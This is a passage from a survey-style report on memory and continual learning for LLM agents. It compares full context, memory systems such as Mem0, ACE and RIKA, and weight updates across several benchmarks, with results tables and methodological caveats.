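Even a real gain may not come from relevant experience. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) compared agents given notes matched to their task with agents given shuffled notes, on four research tasks. With Claude Sonnet, matched notes raised the final score by 14.7 points over no memory, and shuffled notes raised it by 14.9.

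### Full context against dedicated memory

The simplest way to carry experience forward is to keep the whole history in the context. *Continual Learning Bench* compares this with three more selective systems. Mem0 extracts facts after each step and retrieves the ten most relevant ones, ACE maintains a playbook of lessons, and the notepad system lets the model edit its own notes. These are the results in percent when all four used GPT-5.4:

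| System | Reward | Gain | Gain on the November leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full context | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.9 | $18 |
| Mem0 | 15.1 | 20.2 | 22.4 | $18 |
| Notepad | 8.0 | 7.8 | 15.6 | $14 |
| ACE | 4.6 | 8.6 | 7.7 | $63 |

The best system overall was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with full context, which had a reward of 22.3% and a gain of 25.4%. The designers also tested Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, and concluded that full context beats dedicated memory systems. Full context clearly earned higher rewards in the table, but Mem0 matched it on gain in the original results and leads on the leaderboard. Mem0 also earned a higher average reward on the database questions, 0.431 against 0.347.

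Some systems did worse with experience than without it. In the poker sequence, opponents follow fixed rules that a player can learn to exploit, and earlier opponents return later. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won 115 big blinds (a standard bet) over 120 hands, compared with about 317 when it started every hand afresh. In the sales sequence, an agent decided it had overestimated demand for a bed in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. One round later, it decided it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580 over five years.

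In late November 2026, the *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed only the original 12 systems, although the same site ranked much newer models on other tests. Some later results come from separate papers, including *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026), which reports average gains with Claude Opus 4.8 of 10% for Mem0 and 4% for ACE. A newer model therefore didn't by itself make these memory systems learn well.

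### Notes that do harm

In *Reliable Knowledge Acquisition for Continual Learning Agents*, Huang and Ma (2026) measured how often a claim stored in memory makes later work worse. They froze the memories that four existing systems had built on three of the benchmark's sequences, then removed one claim at a time and compared performance on later items with and without it. Between 12% and 33% of the claims were harmful, with Mem0 at the lower end. They counted a claim as harmful only if the 95% confidence interval for its effect was entirely below zero, which should happen by chance for only about 2.5% of harmless claims.

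The paper's own system, RIKA, is stricter about which claims it uses. If feedback from the environment directly establishes a claim, such as which column holds order amounts, RIKA uses it immediately. It uses a generalisation, such as "pending orders don't count towards revenue", only once supporting observations outnumber opposing ones by three. RIKA can stop using a claim if later evidence contradicts it.

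The table gives average rewards in percent over all six sequences, again relative to GPT-5.4 without memory.

| Model | RIKA | Full context | Best of four other memory systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.2 | 18.3 | 14.0 (Mem0) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.1 | 7.4 | 4.9 (Mem0) |
| MiniMax-M3 | 16.3 | 4.3 | 8.2 (ACE) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13.0 | 8.4 | 8.4 (Mem0) |

Full context therefore no longer has the highest average score with any of these models, and with MiniMax-M3 it also scores below ACE. But RIKA had the best result in only 14 of the 24 combinations of model and sequence. With DeepSeek on the radio signals, full context scored 0.518 and RIKA 0.234. Delaying the use of generalisations seems to matter a great deal. When Huang and Ma let RIKA use every claim immediately, its score on the database questions with DeepSeek fell from 0.281 to 0.225, below the 0.256 for full context.

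Notes that are right for one task can also interfere with another, much as training a network on one task can damage its performance on another. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this on repeated kinds of code repair in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*. An agent that used one memory for all tasks did slightly worse than an agent that never updated its memory. Retrieving only notes from the same kind of task raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816 in a controlled comparison.

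Frequently rewriting stored notes is another risk. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model repeatedly consolidated its notes. The notes helped at first, but eventually the system did worse than one with no memory. In *SCLATE* (2026), by contrast, every memory set-up scored higher than no memory on the main test. However, adding a memory system to an agent that already had its own lowered the score in 11 of 50 cases.

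### Facts that change several times

A system that has the full history available can still fail to track what is currently true. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces OAKS, a benchmark in which a model reads a long text in chunks of about 2,000 tokens and answers the same questions after every chunk. One part uses synthetic stories of 65 chunks, and the other uses 39 novels of 26 to 286 chunks, with an average of 78. In both parts, the correct answer to a question changes 4.7 times on average.

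Accuracy is the share of chunks after which the model gives the answer that is correct at that point. These are the percentages when models received all the text so far, or as much as fitted in their context:

| Text and model | Answer changes rarely | Moderately often | Frequently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic stories, average of models | 42.2 | 40.6 | 33.3 |
| Synthetic stories, Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3 | 69.3 | 55.6 |
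| Novels, average of models | 65.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| Novels, Gemini 3 Pro | 80.3 | 75.3 | 73.0 |

The scores for the two kinds of text aren't directly comparable, because the questions about novels are multiple choice.

Kim and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. If a character is in the kitchen for ten chunks of text and then in the garden for ten, a model that *under-updates* keeps answering "kitchen" after the move, possibly for all ten garden chunks. A model that *over-updates* switches to "garden" but changes its answer again when the text mentions another room. Both models could have the same accuracy, even though the first should respond more readily to new information and the second less.

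Retrieving the 30 most relevant chunks made little difference on average. It slightly raised accuracy on questions whose answers rarely changed and slightly lowered it on those whose answers changed often, probably because many old and new passages resemble the question. For Gemini 3 Pro on the synthetic stories, retrieval lowered overall accuracy from 66.3% to 51.3%. Reasoning before answering helped more, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on these stories from 42.9% to 60.3%.

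### Ladders of professional work

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests agents on 120 "ladders", each with five connected assignments from one profession. In one ladder, an engineer's agent lists the bug fixes that affect a computer chip's design. It then diagnoses one of the bugs, adapts the fixes, checks their security and writes a notice for customers. The agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next, and assignments it never reaches count as failures. It works through all the ladders in one fixed order, keeping its notes but not changing its weights.

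The results depend on the model and on the harness, the software that runs the model's tools and manages its notes. The table gives results, in percent, for some of the 17 combinations tested. In the second run, an agent that failed a level was told which broad category it had failed, then had one more try.

| Harness and model | Levels passed, one try | Levels passed, feedback and second try | Whole ladders, feedback and second try |
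|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 42.2 | 47.7 | 23.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 5 | 27.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.8 | 33.2 | 17.5 |
| Hermes-Agent, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.8 | 27.3 | 13.3 |
| OpenClaw, DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.3 | 10.0 | 3.3 |

These rates don't show how much the agents learned. In the second run, the median system passed the first level on 62.5% of ladders and completed all five levels on 8.3%. An agent with a constant 62.5% chance of passing each level would complete a similar share, $0.625^5$ or 9.5%, without learning or forgetting anything. The levels also differ in difficulty, which could mask real learning. The exam's designers didn't include a matched run that resets the agent's memory before each ladder, which they acknowledge would be needed to measure the value of knowledge kept from one ladder to the next.

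### Which changes favour new weights

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight methods on four kinds of change. Two of them, GEPA and ACE, improve the model's instructions without changing its weights. GEPA rewrites the prompt, and ACE maintains its playbook. The others include ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and distillation from the previous model, as in Learning without Forgetting. There are also two compression methods, one that stores a condensed form of the context in a small added component and one that makes temporary weight changes for each input. Most of the experiments use Qwen3-8B, a small model with 8 billion parameters.

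| Kind of change | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated subjects in turn | Distillation was the only method to finish at or above its starting level on all three | GEPA improved by almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it while learning biology |
| Facts that differ between monthly Wikipedia snapshots | Reinforcement learning with the GRPO method picked up some changes without a matching loss on unchanged facts | With distillation, the score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
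| Weak signals in company reports, used to predict share prices | Distillation and one compression method did best on future years | GRPO and the prompt methods did worse on future years |
| Chains of actions in an email application | ACE and fine-tuning both raised success rates | Success still fell as the chains grew longer |

The results for changed facts are the most surprising, because distillation should protect facts that haven't changed. No method learned the changed facts well. GEPA scored highest on them, at 0.24 out of 1, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

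The share-price result is also fragile. Distillation reached about 62% accuracy on future years, but the reports cover only 2015 to 2020, so the last measurement probably uses a single future year.

In the email application, ACE raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-8B's success rate from zero to 40%, but the training used a stronger model's successful examples, so Qwen3-8B was not learning from its own experience.

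### How closely these streams resemble deployment

Unlike the standard task sequences, these tests include a database that changes partway through, poker opponents who return, and novels in which facts change at irregular intervals. Two or three specialists reviewed each sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* for realism.

But the sequences are short, ranging from 12 sales forecasts to 120 poker hands. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has 100 subtasks in each domain, and *EdgeBench* (2026) follows agents for 12 hours of interaction on 134 tasks. Both are still short compared with a year of an assistant's messages. *Continual Learning Exam* has a longer sequence of 600 levels, but each ladder has its own files and starts with fresh application data, so most direct connections span only five levels.

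The designers also decided what there was to learn. The disease and the furniture shop are fictional, the poker opponents never change their rules, and the database migration comes exactly halfway. These choices let evaluators check whether a system has found the hidden structure, but ordinary work may contain much less structure worth learning. Because the benchmark includes only sequences in which experience should help, its gains are weak evidence of how much an average user would benefit from memory.

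Agents also get more feedback than in most chatbot conversations, except in the survival-estimate task, where they receive no scores between items. The top-ranked system showed little learning on that task, but it also has misleading correlations, so missing feedback may not be the main reason.

### Whether context can replace weight updates

The best evidence for relying on context comes from *SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026), which tested written instructions for 20 kinds of task. An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 10.2% of the time without instructions and 74.5% of the time with instructions written by people. The model's weights already held most of the ability these tasks required, and the agent lacked only the right procedure.

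Zhong and colleagues selected tasks on which instructions make a difference, so the result doesn't show how often text is enough. Systems were also much worse than people at writing the instructions, and the best automatic method closed only about 45% of the gap. Repeated revision helped when the feedback came from outside the model, but not when the model relied only on its own judgement.

If a user sends 25 one-kilobyte messages a week, as assumed earlier, and a token is four bytes, that user writes about 325,000 tokens a year. A context of a million tokens could hold a year of these messages, before counting the assistant's replies. The example company's 10,000 users would together write over 3 billion tokens a year, so the company would have to select from their messages, summarise them or train on them.

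Cost grows faster than length if a system rereads everything. If each of $n$ items adds $c$ tokens and the model reads the whole history at every item, it reads

$$c\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}\ \text{tokens}$$

in total. A stream 100 times as long therefore requires about 10,000 times as much reading. Caching makes rereading cheaper, and retrieval avoids most of it but can miss what matters, as it did on the questions that combine two facts in Thede and colleagues' test.

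Updating the weights makes the most sense when the model lacks a skill that is hard to teach through instructions, or when the useful pattern is spread thinly over thousands of examples. The results on new subjects and email chains offer some support for this, but they come mostly from a small model, and larger models may follow written instructions much better.

These two benchmarks can't settle the question because ACE is the only method they both test. *Continual Learning Bench* hasn't yet tested any system that updates its weights, while *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* tests neither full context nor retrieval. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) recommends including a full-history baseline to check whether a memory system adds anything beyond more text. Also running a weight-updating method on the same stream with the same budget would allow a comparison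 between context and training.
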